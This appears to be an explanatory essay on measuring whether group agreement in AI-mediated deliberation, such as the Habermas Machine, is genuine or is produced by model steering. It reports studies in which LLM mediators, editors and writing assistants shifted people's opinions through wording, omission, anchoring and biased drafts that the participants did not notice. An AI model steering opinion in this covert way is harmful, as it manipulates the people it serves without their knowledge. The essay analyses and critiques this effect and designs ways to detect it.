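# Telling genuine convergence apart from model steering in AI-mediated deliberation

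## What an AI mediator does and why its influence is hard to see

AI-mediated deliberation is group discussion in which a large language model (LLM) does some of a human mediator's work. An LLM is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. In deliberation, people exchange views and reasons on a shared question before they decide it or advise on it. The best-known public example is the citizens' assembly, in which organisers pick a small, representative group by lot to discuss a contentious issue. Assemblies are expensive and slow, and they only work with limited numbers of people. Researchers have therefore tried using a model as the mediator, because it can take in everyone's opinion and reply within seconds.

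A mediator is the person or model that collects a group's views and writes to the group to help it find agreement. Often it writes a group statement, a text that the members could jointly endorse. To measure changes of mind, researchers ask each participant before and after the session to rate on a numbered scale how far they agree with a fixed proposition, such as "the voting age should be 16". If these position ratings start far apart and finish close together, participants may have considered each other's reasons and found common ground. But they read those reasons in text that a model wrote, so they may instead have moved toward a side that the text favoured. Steering is the part of the change that would have been different if an equally competent mediator with another lean (a prior tendency to favour one side) had served the same group.

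### The Habermas Machine, step by step

The most prominent AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, October 2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under idealised conditions will reach agreement. It is a "caucus" mediator, a term from ordinary mediation practice for a mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes something that all of them might accept.

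A session lasts about an hour and covers three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The group usually has five members, who never talk to one another directly. They first give their position ratings. Then, for each question, every participant has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words, normally a position with some justification.

The opinions go to a generative model, which drafts sixteen candidate group statements. The model is a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The team fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on opinions from earlier sessions paired with group statements that participants had rated as high quality.

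A second, much smaller model predicts how each member would rank the sixteen candidates. It takes one person's opinion and one candidate statement and returns a score, r, for how much that person is likely to agree. The team trained it on rankings that earlier participants had actually given, using the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

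Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the real rankings. The machine can then sort the sixteen candidates for each member without asking that member.

The predicted rankings then serve as ballots in a simulated election that uses the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting. For every pair of candidates, the method counts how many voters prefer each one to the other. It then finds chains of pairwise victories (A beats B, B beats C) and rates each chain by its weakest victory. The winner is a candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back. Tessler and colleagues chose this kind of rule partly because near-identical candidates do not split the vote under it, which matters when a language model produces the candidates.

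The machine runs this procedure several times, so participants receive more than one statement. They rate and rank the statements, and their rankings decide the winner under the same rule used in the simulated vote. Each member then privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to produce revised statements through the same process of drafting, prediction and simulated voting. Participants rank those too, choose between the initial winner and the revised one, and answer a short survey about whether their view changed. After the third question, they give their position ratings again.

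Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but they did not see the drafts that lost the simulated elections or one another's opinions. So nobody in the group could compare a statement with the opinions it was based on and check whether it was a fair compromise.

### Live facilitators and other designs

A facilitator takes part in the discussion itself. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, put one into a text chat where three people had to choose a job candidate. Their software checks the chat every ten seconds. When it finds a new message, one LLM rates how helpful each of three interventions would be, from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to someone who has gone quiet, or a devil's-advocate message against a consensus that is forming too fast. If the top score exceeds 70, a second LLM writes the message, and the software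 discards it if somebody has posted in the meantime. In one version the whole group sees the message; in another, each member has a private facilitator. In both, people read each other's own words, and the model influences them through when it interrupts and what it brings back up. In caucus mediation, such as the Habermas Machine, everything a participant learns about the others passes through the model.

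Other designs give the model a smaller or larger role. The online platform Pol.is lets participants submit short statements and vote on other people's, then groups voters by their pattern of votes. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that this maps a disagreement without resolving it, while the Habermas Machine distils a single text. Of these systems, *Habermolt* gives AI the largest role, with AI representatives deliberating on their users' behalf. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later paper about the Habermas Machine, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest gentler uses: a one-to-one coach that helps people work out what they think before the group meets, or a drafting tool whose output a human mediator edits.

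### Tilting a result without arguing

Any of these systems can shift a group's position without arguing for one. A mediator that announced its support for votes at 16 would be easy to catch, but the choices described below are harder to notice because they look like clerical work.

An AI mediator can affect which opinions get into the text. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues describes several points where this happens in the Habermas Machine. The generative model may draft a set of candidate statements in which some members' views barely appear, and even a fair vote can't select a statement that was never drafted. The original system ensured only that the model did not propose exactly the same statement twice. The ranking model may be less accurate for people who are underrepresented in its training data or who write in non-standard English, in which case the simulated election misrecords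 their votes. The counting rule also determines how much weight a minority gets, though outsiders can at least inspect that rule.

Then there is the wording of the compromise. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had LLMs polish people's social media posts under explicit instructions to preserve the original voice and meaning, and found that the edits still shifted the stance in a consistent direction on many contested topics. They describe the effect with a simple formula. Put opinions on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). A person who holds opinion x comes across to readers as holding

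y = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

where ν is the opinion that the AI treats as neutral and m, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original that survives. If m is 0.8 and ν is 0.6, a mildly opposed writer at 0.3 reads as 0.36. Nobody would notice that in a single post. But the same pull acts on every post, so the AI behaves, in their phrase, like an "invisible neighbor" with one fixed opinion who talks to everybody. Social media is not a mediated group, and a mediator that merges five opinions has a good deal more freedom than an editor of one. In an example session on compulsory voting from the supplementary material to the *Science* paper, the winning statement proposed that government invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout, an idea that no participant had put forward. It may have been an excellent idea! It was still the model's.

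Repetition matters most in live chat. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three who had five minutes to agree on how to divide a donation among charities. It concluded from the transcripts that facilitators tended to restate splits that a participant had suggested, including unusual ones. Once a summary repeats an outlying proposal, even accurately, that proposal becomes a number for everyone else to adjust from, which psychologists call an anchor.

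Omission is the hardest to notice because readers of a summary can't see what it left out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), a benchmark of model-written summaries of public opinions, found that LLMs tend to under-represent minority stances and that the order in which opinions arrive affects the summary. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) likewise reports that summaries change the framing of their source and favour material according to its place in the text. If the order of opinions is random, this effect will push some groups one way and some the other, but if supporters of a measure tend to submit first, it will push in the same direction every time.

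The Habermas Machine's critique round is a partial remedy. Members can object if the group statement leaves out their own argument, but they can't tell whether it leaves out other members' arguments, because they never saw them.

### Why a group may end closer together

Suppose five people rate the statement "the voting age should be 16" on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. Their ratings are 2, 2, 4, 6 and 6 before the session and 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6 afterwards. The two opponents have become neutral and the neutral member now leans in favour, but the ratings don't show why.

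Perhaps they exchanged reasons, and the opponents revised their view because they were persuaded by a point they had not considered, that many 16-year-olds work. Advocates of deliberation hope for this kind of change.

They may also have felt pressure to conform. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) distinguishes compliance, where people go along with a group because they want its acceptance, from private acceptance, where they come to think the group may be better informed than they are. To separate the two, the study placed students in a discussion where everyone else opposed their view, and recorded each student's private opinion before and after. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) replicated Solomon Asch's classic experiment, in which people misjudge the length of a line after hearing others unanimously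 give a wrong answer, and found that the pressure extends to political opinions. In caucus mediation, participants don't see each other's reactions, but they still learn from a group statement where the group supposedly stands. A private rating at the end guards against compliance reasonably well, but it doesn't show whether someone found the argument good or just thought that four other people were probably right.

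The procedure itself could cause the convergence. Writing out a justification, reading a moderate draft and then criticising it might soften anybody's view, regardless of who or what wrote the draft. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence may come from caucus mediation as such rather than from any special property of the AI. They also worry that participants might prefer a revised statement merely because they had put effort into it. On this account, the mediator is necessary, but replacing it with one that has a different lean would not change the outcome.

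Alternatively, the text may have been slanted, meaning that it expressed a different position from the one the group's own opinions would justify. This is easy to miss. Suppose each member moves halfway from their own rating towards the text's position. If that position is 4, the group's own average, the ratings become 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5. If it is 6, they become 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6, as in the example. The gap between the lowest and highest ratings shrinks from four points to two in both cases, so measuring how far the group came together cannot distinguish the fair text from the slanted one. Only the average differs, and a one-point rise in one group's average is also what a good argument for votes at 16 would produce.

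Lastly, the change may be an artefact of measurement. If researchers select groups because their first ratings disagreed, some of that disagreement was due to chance, and a second rating would show less of it even without any discussion. Participants may also guess that the researchers are looking for agreement and try to provide it. Dropouts can also bias the result. Parisi and colleagues sensibly excluded a whole group whenever one member left, but if the people who leave are those who disagree most with the others, the remaining groups will appear to agree more than the original groups did. Artefacts can also hide a change. Parisi and colleagues note a possible ceiling effect, where groups score so high on agreement without help that a facilitator has little room to improve them.

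Several of these explanations can be true of one group at once. In caucus mediation, the same sentences contain both the reasons and the slant, so even a careful reader of the transcript may not be able to separate them.

### Testing a claim that the model was not responsible

Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with the Habermas Machine, and separate groups tended to move in the same direction on some controversial questions. The summary of their *Science* paper concludes, "These shifts were not attributable to biases in the AI". That may well be right, but it is a claim about what the same groups would have come to think under a different mediator. Nobody can observe one group under two mediators at the same time, so researchers have to estimate the unobserved outcome by comparing groups.

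Random assignment uses chance to decide who gets which mediator, so systematic differences between the people are unlikely to explain a difference in outcomes. *Research Resources*, the guidance from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such trials, gives a coin flip, a die roll and a lottery as examples. Participants who do not receive the treatment form the control group, and researchers judge the treatment by comparing this group's outcomes with those of the participants who do receive it, as What Works' *will this policy work* (2020), a UK government blog post, describes. Deliberation studies should normally assign whole groups at random, because members who read the same statement do not change their minds independently.

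The standard error estimates how much a result, such as the difference between two averages, would vary across repeated samples of the same size from the same population. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the result, so a difference of 0.3 rating points with a standard error of 0.1 gives an interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.5. *On variation and uncertainty* (Leppink, O'Sullivan and Winston, 2016) explains that, if the statistical assumptions are realistic, intervals constructed this way would contain the true value in 95% of all possible samples, and any particular interval may be one that doesn't. The paper corrects the common misreading that there is a 95% chance that the true value lies between the two numbers.

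## Defining convergence, drift and steering so they can be measured

Researchers have used several different measures to show that a group came together, and a confidence interval is only as useful as the measure it is calculated for. One of these measures can rise even when the members are just as far apart as before.

### Convergence and drift

Convergence is a fall in the spread of a group's position ratings, and the standard measure of spread is the variance. For a group of n people with ratings y₁ to yₙ and average ȳ,

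V = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (n − 1)

A group has converged if V is smaller after the session than before. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a cruder measure than V, the distance between the group's highest and lowest ratings.

Tessler and colleagues used something else for the Habermas Machine, an index they call "group agreement". It compares the share of members on the "agree" side of the scale with the share on the "disagree" side:

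G = |share agreeing − share disagreeing|

A group split four against one has a G of 60 percentage points, and an evenly split group has a G of 0. Neutral members count in the total but in neither share. The study found that the machine left groups less divided, meaning that G rose by about eight points on average. In the first of the study's three main cohorts, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

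Drift is a shift of the average in one direction across many groups. With K groups,

D = (1/K) Σ (average after − average before)

This only makes sense if every group rates the same proposition, or if the researcher has aligned the scales so that a higher number means the same thing on each. Most of the Habermas Machine experiments drew on a pool of about 5,500 questions. For the virtual citizens' assembly, Tessler and colleagues gave every group the same nine questions, so they could look for drift on each. Ratings of the proposition that the UK should try to reduce its prison population rose by 0.58 points, and the share agreeing rose from 60% to 75%. Support for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

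Suppose five people rate a proposition 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. The table shows four ways their session might end.

| | Ratings | Average | V | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Convergence to 4 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Convergence to 5 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 80 |
| Convergence to 3 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 80 |
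| Parallel shift | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |

When the group converges to 4, the variance falls by four fifths and G stays at zero, because one supporter still faces one opponent. In the parallel shift, everybody moves up a point, so the members are no closer together, yet G rises to 40 because the neutral member has crossed to the "agree" side and one opponent has become neutral. G can therefore rise through drift alone. Tessler and colleagues recoded the ratings so that a higher number meant closer to the group's initial majority, found a rise of about half a point, and distinguished this shift from convergence by calling it "parallel belief updating". A study that reports both V and D avoids the problem, and can keep G as a description of how lopsided the group has become.

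### Steering is a difference between two outcomes

Suppose mediator A favours the proposition and mediator B opposes it, and the same five people would converge to an average of 5 with A and 3 with B. V would fall to 0.5 and G would rise to 80 with either mediator, so a measure of steering has to compare the averages.

Write Y(A) for the average final rating that a group would have if A served it, and Y(B) for the same group's average if B did. Steering is

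S = E[Y(A) − Y(B)]

where E means the average over all the groups of interest. In the example S is 5 − 3 = 2 points. The group starts from the same ratings in both terms, so it makes no difference whether Y is the final rating or the change. When a study covers several questions, the scale for each has to run towards A's side, or else a push upwards on one question will cancel a push downwards on another.

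Steering can be large when drift is zero. If A serves half of the groups and B serves the other half, and the average rises by a point in one half and falls by a point in the other, D is 0 and S is 2. Drift can also occur without steering. If both mediators would bring the groups to 5, D is 1 and S is 0, so the difference between A and B did not move anybody. The cause might have been a good argument or a lean that A and B share. S is measured for a particular pair of mediators, and a small value for one pair does not guarantee a small value for another.

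The size of an opinion change does not show its direction, though the two are easily confused. Before a three-person discussion, Li and colleagues had some participants talk for seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to ask neutral questions that would help them reflect. Others reflected in writing without help, and a third set watched an unrelated video. After this stage, 30.1% of the chatbot users had changed their rating, against 17.4% of the video watchers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a shift could be reflection or "undesirable AI steering". By the end of the group discussion, the average size of the change was similar across conditions, at 0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 with written reflection and 0.79 with the video. They take this similarity as a sign that the chatbot does not systematically steer people.

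I doubt it would persuade a sceptic, since mediators A and B above also move people by equal amounts (one point each, on average) in opposite directions. Their data on direction are more relevant. Across the three conditions, participants moved about a third of a point against live facial recognition by police and about the same against work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for low-income people. The direction did not differ by condition. The participants who watched the video had never used the chatbot, so this kind of drift can occur without an AI.

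### Who changed places with whom

All of these measures use only the group's ratings before and after, ignoring who gave which rating. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) argues that this discards important information. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the average, the change looks like conformity or a statistical artefact, but if sceptics become supporters while supporters develop doubts, it looks more like people reconsidering.

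To tell these apart they use Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Take every pair of people and check whether the one with the higher rating before the session still has the higher rating afterwards:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

In the parallel shift in the table, everyone keeps their rank, so τ is 1. But the group could also reach 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 if four people stayed put and the one at 2 moved to 7. The average and variance would be the same, but four of the ten pairs would have swapped order, so τ would be (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

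Goyal and colleagues calculated τ for two large online deliberative polls run with Meta, one in 2022 about the metaverse and one in 2023 about generative AI. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue in small groups, asks experts questions and then answers the survey again. The 2022 event had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. Each event had a randomly assigned control group that answered only the two surveys.

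Deliberation reordered people more than the control condition did on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 (97%) and 41 of the 44 in 2023 (93%). The effect was very consistent but not large. In 2022, the median τ was 0.248 for those who deliberated and 0.296 for the controls, which means that about 62% and 65% of pairs of people, respectively, kept their order.

Goyal and colleagues read the reordering as a sign of genuine reconsideration. That is plausible for their polls, where people heard both sides, but τ wouldn't be enough to show it with an AI mediator. A slanted statement that won over only the least committed opponents would also reorder a group, as in the jump from 2 to 7, and an excellent argument that moved everybody up a point would leave τ at 1. A low τ is evidence that the whole group wasn't simply squeezed towards the middle, but it doesn't show whether a mediator with a different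 lean would have produced a different result.

### People who never deliberate also converge

The control groups in these polls are the best argument against judging a mediator by before-and-after ratings. They read nothing and discussed nothing, and their variance still fell on nearly every question. In 2022 the median fall was 6.8% for the controls and 4.0% for the people who deliberated. Without controls, a researcher would have reported that deliberation brought people together by 4%. Next to the controls, it seems to have left them slightly further apart than a second survey alone would have done. In 2023 the order was the other way round, with a fall of 9.3% after deliberation and 5.8% without. (Goyal and colleagues take the variance across all respondents to a question, so these figures do not show whether each small group converged.)

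Answering a survey can change how people answer it the next time, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. Answers can also shift because of regression to the mean. An extreme rating is often partly due to chance, so people who start at the extremes tend to move closer to the average.

Goyal and colleagues measure this inward movement as the correlation between people's first ratings and the later change in their ratings, with the sign reversed. If people answered at random both times, the result would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, even though nobody had softened their view. The median in 2022 was 0.591 for those who deliberated and 0.582 for the controls, so almost all of the apparent softening would have appeared without deliberation.

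Selecting groups for disagreement makes the problem worse. Suppose everybody's settled view is 4, but on any given day each person is equally likely to answer 3, 4 or 5. A researcher who wants lively discussions picks groups of three in which somebody answered 3 and somebody answered 5, so the gap between the highest and lowest answers is 2 points in every group. If the researcher asks again the next day, with no discussion in between, the gap will average 1.33 points. It will have shrunk by a third even though nobody's settled view has changed.

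Li and colleagues did select groups this way, with good reason, because they wanted at least one supporter and one opponent in each where possible. They measured convergence from a second rating, taken after the reflection stage, which helps somewhat. But 83% of the video watchers gave the same answer both times, presumably repeating many of the accidental ones. The main protection is that the researchers built the groups by the same rule in every condition. During the discussion, the extremes moved closer by 0.56 points in the chatbot groups, 0.45 in the written-reflection groups and 0.37 in the video groups. Without the other conditions, the researchers would have credited the chatbot with all 0.56 points, although about two thirds of that convergence also occurred in groups that had watched an irrelevant video before the discussion.

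Studies should therefore report the fall in V with the mediator minus the fall in V without it, and apply the same subtraction to D.

### Why statistics cannot split argument from influence afterwards

Random assignment lets a study estimate S. A study might also try to divide S into a part that came from the arguments people heard and a part that came from other influences, such as flattering wording or the impression that everybody else already agreed. Statisticians use mediation analysis to divide an effect by the route it took. In this technique, a "mediator" is any variable that lies between a cause and its effect, not someone or something that mediates a discussion. Here the mediator would be the arguments, M.

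Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, set out the problem formally. Let M(A) be the arguments a group would hear with mediator A, and let Y(A, m) be its final average if A served it and it heard the arguments m. Then

whole effect = Y(A, M(A)) − Y(B, M(B))

through arguments = Y(A, M(A)) − Y(A, M(B))

by other routes = Y(A, M(B)) − Y(B, M(B))

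The last two lines add up to the first. Both contain Y(A, M(B)), which is where the group would end up if A were its mediator but its members heard the arguments B would have given them. Randomising the mediator lets researchers estimate the whole effect, because some groups get A and others get B. No group gets the mixed case, so researchers never observe it.

To fill the gap, an analyst has to assume that among similar groups with the same mediator, the arguments each group heard were effectively random. In a deliberation they aren't, because the members supply them. A well-informed group will write better arguments and may also be harder to persuade. Researchers can adjust for knowledge if they measure it beforehand, but they can't adjust in the same way for anything the mediator changed, even if they measured it. For example, a good first statement may increase members' trust. That trust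 may lead them to write more careful critiques, which alter the next statement, and may also make them more willing to accept it. Imai and colleagues worked out what the data can show without this assumption when both M and Y have only two values. The range of possible answers for the argument route always includes zero, so one ordinary experiment can't establish whether that route pushed opinion up or down.

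In a third deliberation, with 617 participants and no control group, Goyal and colleagues used language models to code 6,232 statements from the discussion. Each extra point of support voiced in a group, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a shift of 1.6 points in the group's average opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10. The association was stronger where speakers backed up their statements with examples, while the novelty of what they said made no detectable difference. This pattern looks like persuasion by reasons, but Goyal and colleagues warn against a causal reading, because participants already convinced by the briefing materials would both speak up in favour and finish with higher ratings. When they repeated the analysis with people who had said nothing on the topic, they still found a shift of 1.19 points. This is only partly reassuring, because the silent participants had read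 the same briefing.

Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing causal mechanisms in survey experiments*, make the general complaint that measuring an intermediate step "breaks" the experiment by mixing observational data into a randomised comparison. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, go further, arguing that some threats to this kind of inference remain even in experiments.

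Researchers can be misled by two clean experiments, one showing that the mediator changes the arguments and the other showing that the arguments change minds. Imai and colleagues point out that both average effects can be positive while the mediator's average effect on opinion through the arguments is negative. For example, half of the participants might hear three more arguments for votes at 16 with A than with B, and each one might irritate them into moving half a point against. The other half might hear one fewer, when each would have moved them a full point in favour. Using A instead of B then lowers support by 1.5 points in the first half and 1 point in the second, an average fall of 1.25. But on average A supplies one extra argument and an argument raises support by a quarter of a point, so multiplying the two averages gives a rise of 0.25.

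Another objection is that the mediator affects which arguments the group hears, a problem that better statistics wouldn't solve. A mediator that leans towards votes at 16 can steer by including the point about 16-year-olds who work and leaving out the best argument on the other side. The analysis would count both this slanted selection and fair persuasion as effects "through arguments", so even a perfect split would not separate them.

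### Experiments that also control the arguments

Researchers can take the choice of arguments away from the mediator in part of the study. Imai and colleagues call this a parallel design. In one half of the sample, researchers randomize only whether a group gets A or B, and each mediator picks its own arguments. In the other half, they also randomize which list of arguments the mediator has to work from.

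Suppose that the gap between A and B is 2 points when they choose arguments freely and 0.5 points when both must use the same list. The half-point can't come from the choice of arguments, so it must come from how A and B wrote them up, including order and emphasis. This is a simple randomised comparison. Attributing the other 1.5 points to selection requires assuming that the gap between A and B would be the same for each group whatever list it received. Researchers can't check this assumption for individual groups, but they can check whether the average gap changes from one list to another.

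The design also assumes that an imposed argument has the same effect as one that came up naturally. Participants who sense that an argument was planted may react to the planting instead of the argument. In a brain-stimulation experiment that Imai and colleagues discuss, every subject wore the same apparatus and none knew whether it was on. The equivalent here would be statements that look alike in both halves of the study.

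Their crossover design puts the same people through both conditions in turn while holding the intermediate variable at its first value. It seems a poor fit because it works only if nothing carries over from the first round, and people will still know the arguments they heard there. An alternative is to encourage a mediator to use certain arguments without forcing it to, but the results apply only to the groups where the encouragement changed what people read.

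### What "genuine" should mean

Habermas offers one account of a genuine change of mind. He distinguishes strategic action, where people choose efficient means to their own ends, from communicative action, where they coordinate through shared norms (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jürgen Habermas*). For Habermas (1998), "rationally motivated 'yes' or 'no' responses" are what allow a discussion to take each person's interests into account. On this view, convergence is genuine if the members said yes because of the reasons and could just as well have said no.

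*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that Tessler and colleagues misread Habermas when they named their machine after him. Habermas thought participants must be open to agreement, which is a condition on how they talk to each other. He did not make agreement the goal, and in 2022 he called consensus "unattainable". Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine has to end with an agreed text and cannot end by finding that two positions are irreconcilable. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) adds that participants never argue with one another, so their changes of position result from an algorithm's calculation of what they will find acceptable rather than from an exchange of reasons.

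The second charge goes too far. Participants usually gave reasons for their opinions, and the group statements could pass those reasons on. The calculation selects a text, but a person still has to read it and find something in it that changes their mind. Tessler and colleagues also partly answer the first charge by pointing out that a group statement can set out a range of opinions, and that members may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement".

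That argument defends the statement but not the outcome measures. A group that talks honestly and finds that it disagrees more deeply than it thought will score badly on both V and G. In the 2022 poll, disagreement rose on 28 of the 71 questions among people who had deliberated, and it would be strange to call those 28 discussions failures. Researchers can accept Palomo Hernández's point and keep the measures if they treat a change in V as a description of what happened and don't count a fall as a success.

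An experiment can test whether the outcome depended on the mediator's lean, which is what S measures. It can also partly test whether the reasons changed people's ratings. Researchers could give some groups a full statement and others the same position with the reasons removed. If the ratings moved just as far without the reasons, the reasons can't have mattered much. Comparing mediators can't establish whether the reasons were good or whether the group ought to have agreed. That requires an outside standard, such as how people moved when they deliberated on the same question without a machine.

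S also does not measure whether people moved for good reasons. If A includes a sound argument that nobody in the group had thought of and B leaves it out, the resulting gap is steering by definition, even though everybody who moved did so for a good reason. If five people move slightly towards the middle to keep the peace, and would do so whoever wrote the statement, S is zero even though none of them was persuaded of anything.

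## Why participants' reports and satisfaction ratings cannot settle the question

Researchers cannot measure S by asking participants, because someone who has spent an hour with mediator A does not know what they would have thought after an hour with mediator B. Studies commonly ask people whether they changed their mind, why they did, and whether they found the process fair or satisfying. The answers are often interesting, and they are easier to collect than a measurement of steering, which requires two mediators and many groups. But many of them are less reliable than they seem, even on the questions the researchers asked.

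### Whether people changed their minds

A person asked "Did the discussion make you more or less supportive of votes at 16?" has to work out what they think now and what they would have thought without the discussion, then compare the two. Graham and Coppock (2021) argue in *Asking About Attitude Change* that people often skip the comparison and report what they think now, which is called response substitution. In 2017 a pollster asked voters in Alabama whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican running for the Senate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% answered "more likely". Most of them probably meant that they supported him despite the allegations.

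Graham and Coppock checked such answers against randomised experiments. One concerned Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Among people who read about the accusation and were then asked how it changed their support, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. In a separate part of the sample, only a random half read about the accusation, and everybody rated their support for him on a seven-point scale. The accusation lowered support by about two points among Republicans and had no detectable effect among Democrats, the opposite of the pattern in the self-reports.

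Graham and Coppock made 20 comparisons of this kind, with ten pieces of information and two parties. The change question pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of them. A coin would have been wrong about ten times! (Some of the true effects were close to zero, where the sign of the experimental result is mostly noise, so no question could have scored perfectly.)

They recommend a "counterfactual format" instead. People rate their attitude, then imagine that they had never learned the information and rate it again, and the researcher subtracts one rating from the other to estimate the information's effect. According to *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)*, the estimate had the wrong sign in only 3 of the 20 comparisons, and in two of those three neither it nor the experimental benchmark was distinguishable from zero. Some agreement is built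 in, because the counterfactual estimate reuses the ratings from which the benchmark comes, but the counterfactual format still looks like the better way to ask.

A deliberation study could use the counterfactual format, which asks people how they would have answered in different circumstances. In the vaccine-confidence example on Coppock's page *counterfactual format*, people say how they would have answered before the announcement of a pause. Participants in a mediated group could rate a proposal to let people vote at 16, then say how they would have rated it had they never read the group statement. If a random half of the groups read no statement, their ratings would show how accurate the guesses were. Graham and Coppock ran 40 such checks and found a significant gap between guesses and real answers in 12. They therefore treat the result as a measure of what people believe caused their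 attitudes, which may differ from the actual causes.

Participants may also sincerely report no change because they have forgotten their old view. In the research that Graham and Coppock review, people tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. The classic demonstration is Goethals and Reckman's *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973). They recorded high-school students' views on busing for racial integration, and later put the students in discussions with a confederate who had prepared strong arguments for the other side. The students' opinions moved, but when asked to recall their original answers, they gave ones close to their new opinions.

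Response substitution tends to inflate reports of change and faulty memory tends to deflate them, so a researcher can't correct for both by assuming that everyone exaggerates. Position ratings taken before and after the session avoid the problem because participants don't have to recall their earlier positions. A researcher who has these ratings gains little by also asking participants whether their positions changed.

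### Why they changed

Asking participants for their reasons seems more promising. If someone who opposed letting 16-year-olds vote says she changed her mind because many of them work and pay tax, it sounds as if the argument persuaded her.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives the best-known reason to doubt people's explanations of their own judgements. In one experiment, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and explained their choice by the knit or feel of the fabric. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements and instead offer a plausible theory, much as an onlooker would.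 The theory may be correct, but the speaker's confidence does not show whether it is.

As with the shoppers, the order of the group statements might affect how participants rank them, and no one would give that as a reason.

Choice-blindness experiments get people to explain answers they never gave. During the 2010 Swedish general election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked voters to fill in a survey on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They used sleight of hand to alter the answers so that each voter appeared to belong to the other camp, then asked the voter to explain them. Participants detected no more than 22% of the alterations, and many argued for positions opposite to the ones they had just marked (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013).

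These voters could reason well about politics, but an experimenter had supplied the answers they were defending, so their reasons did not cause those answers. A fluent justification for a new opinion is therefore weak evidence about where the opinion came from. A participant who cites working teenagers may have been persuaded by that point, or may have drifted towards the group statement first and then taken the most convenient argument from it.

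Asking for reasons can also change the opinion. In a later choice-blindness study by Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), people's attitudes shifted towards the false answers they had accepted, and shifted more if they had also argued for them. Part of the shift remained a week later. Researchers should therefore take the final position rating before asking anyone to explain it. The Habermas Machine sessions had a milder version of the problem, because participants answered a survey after each question about whether and how their view had changed, but gave their final position ratings only at the end of the session. Someone who has just told the researchers that they moved closer to the group has a reason to give a rating that fits.

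### Influence that people do not notice

Writing assistants offer a more direct test, because researchers can give an assistant a known bias and then ask people whether it affected them. In an early example, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant biased for or against it. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with a biased assistant took its side in their paragraphs twice as often as people who wrote without AI, and that significantly more of them went on to say they shared its view. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift was probably temporary and no greater than what advertising ordinarily produces.

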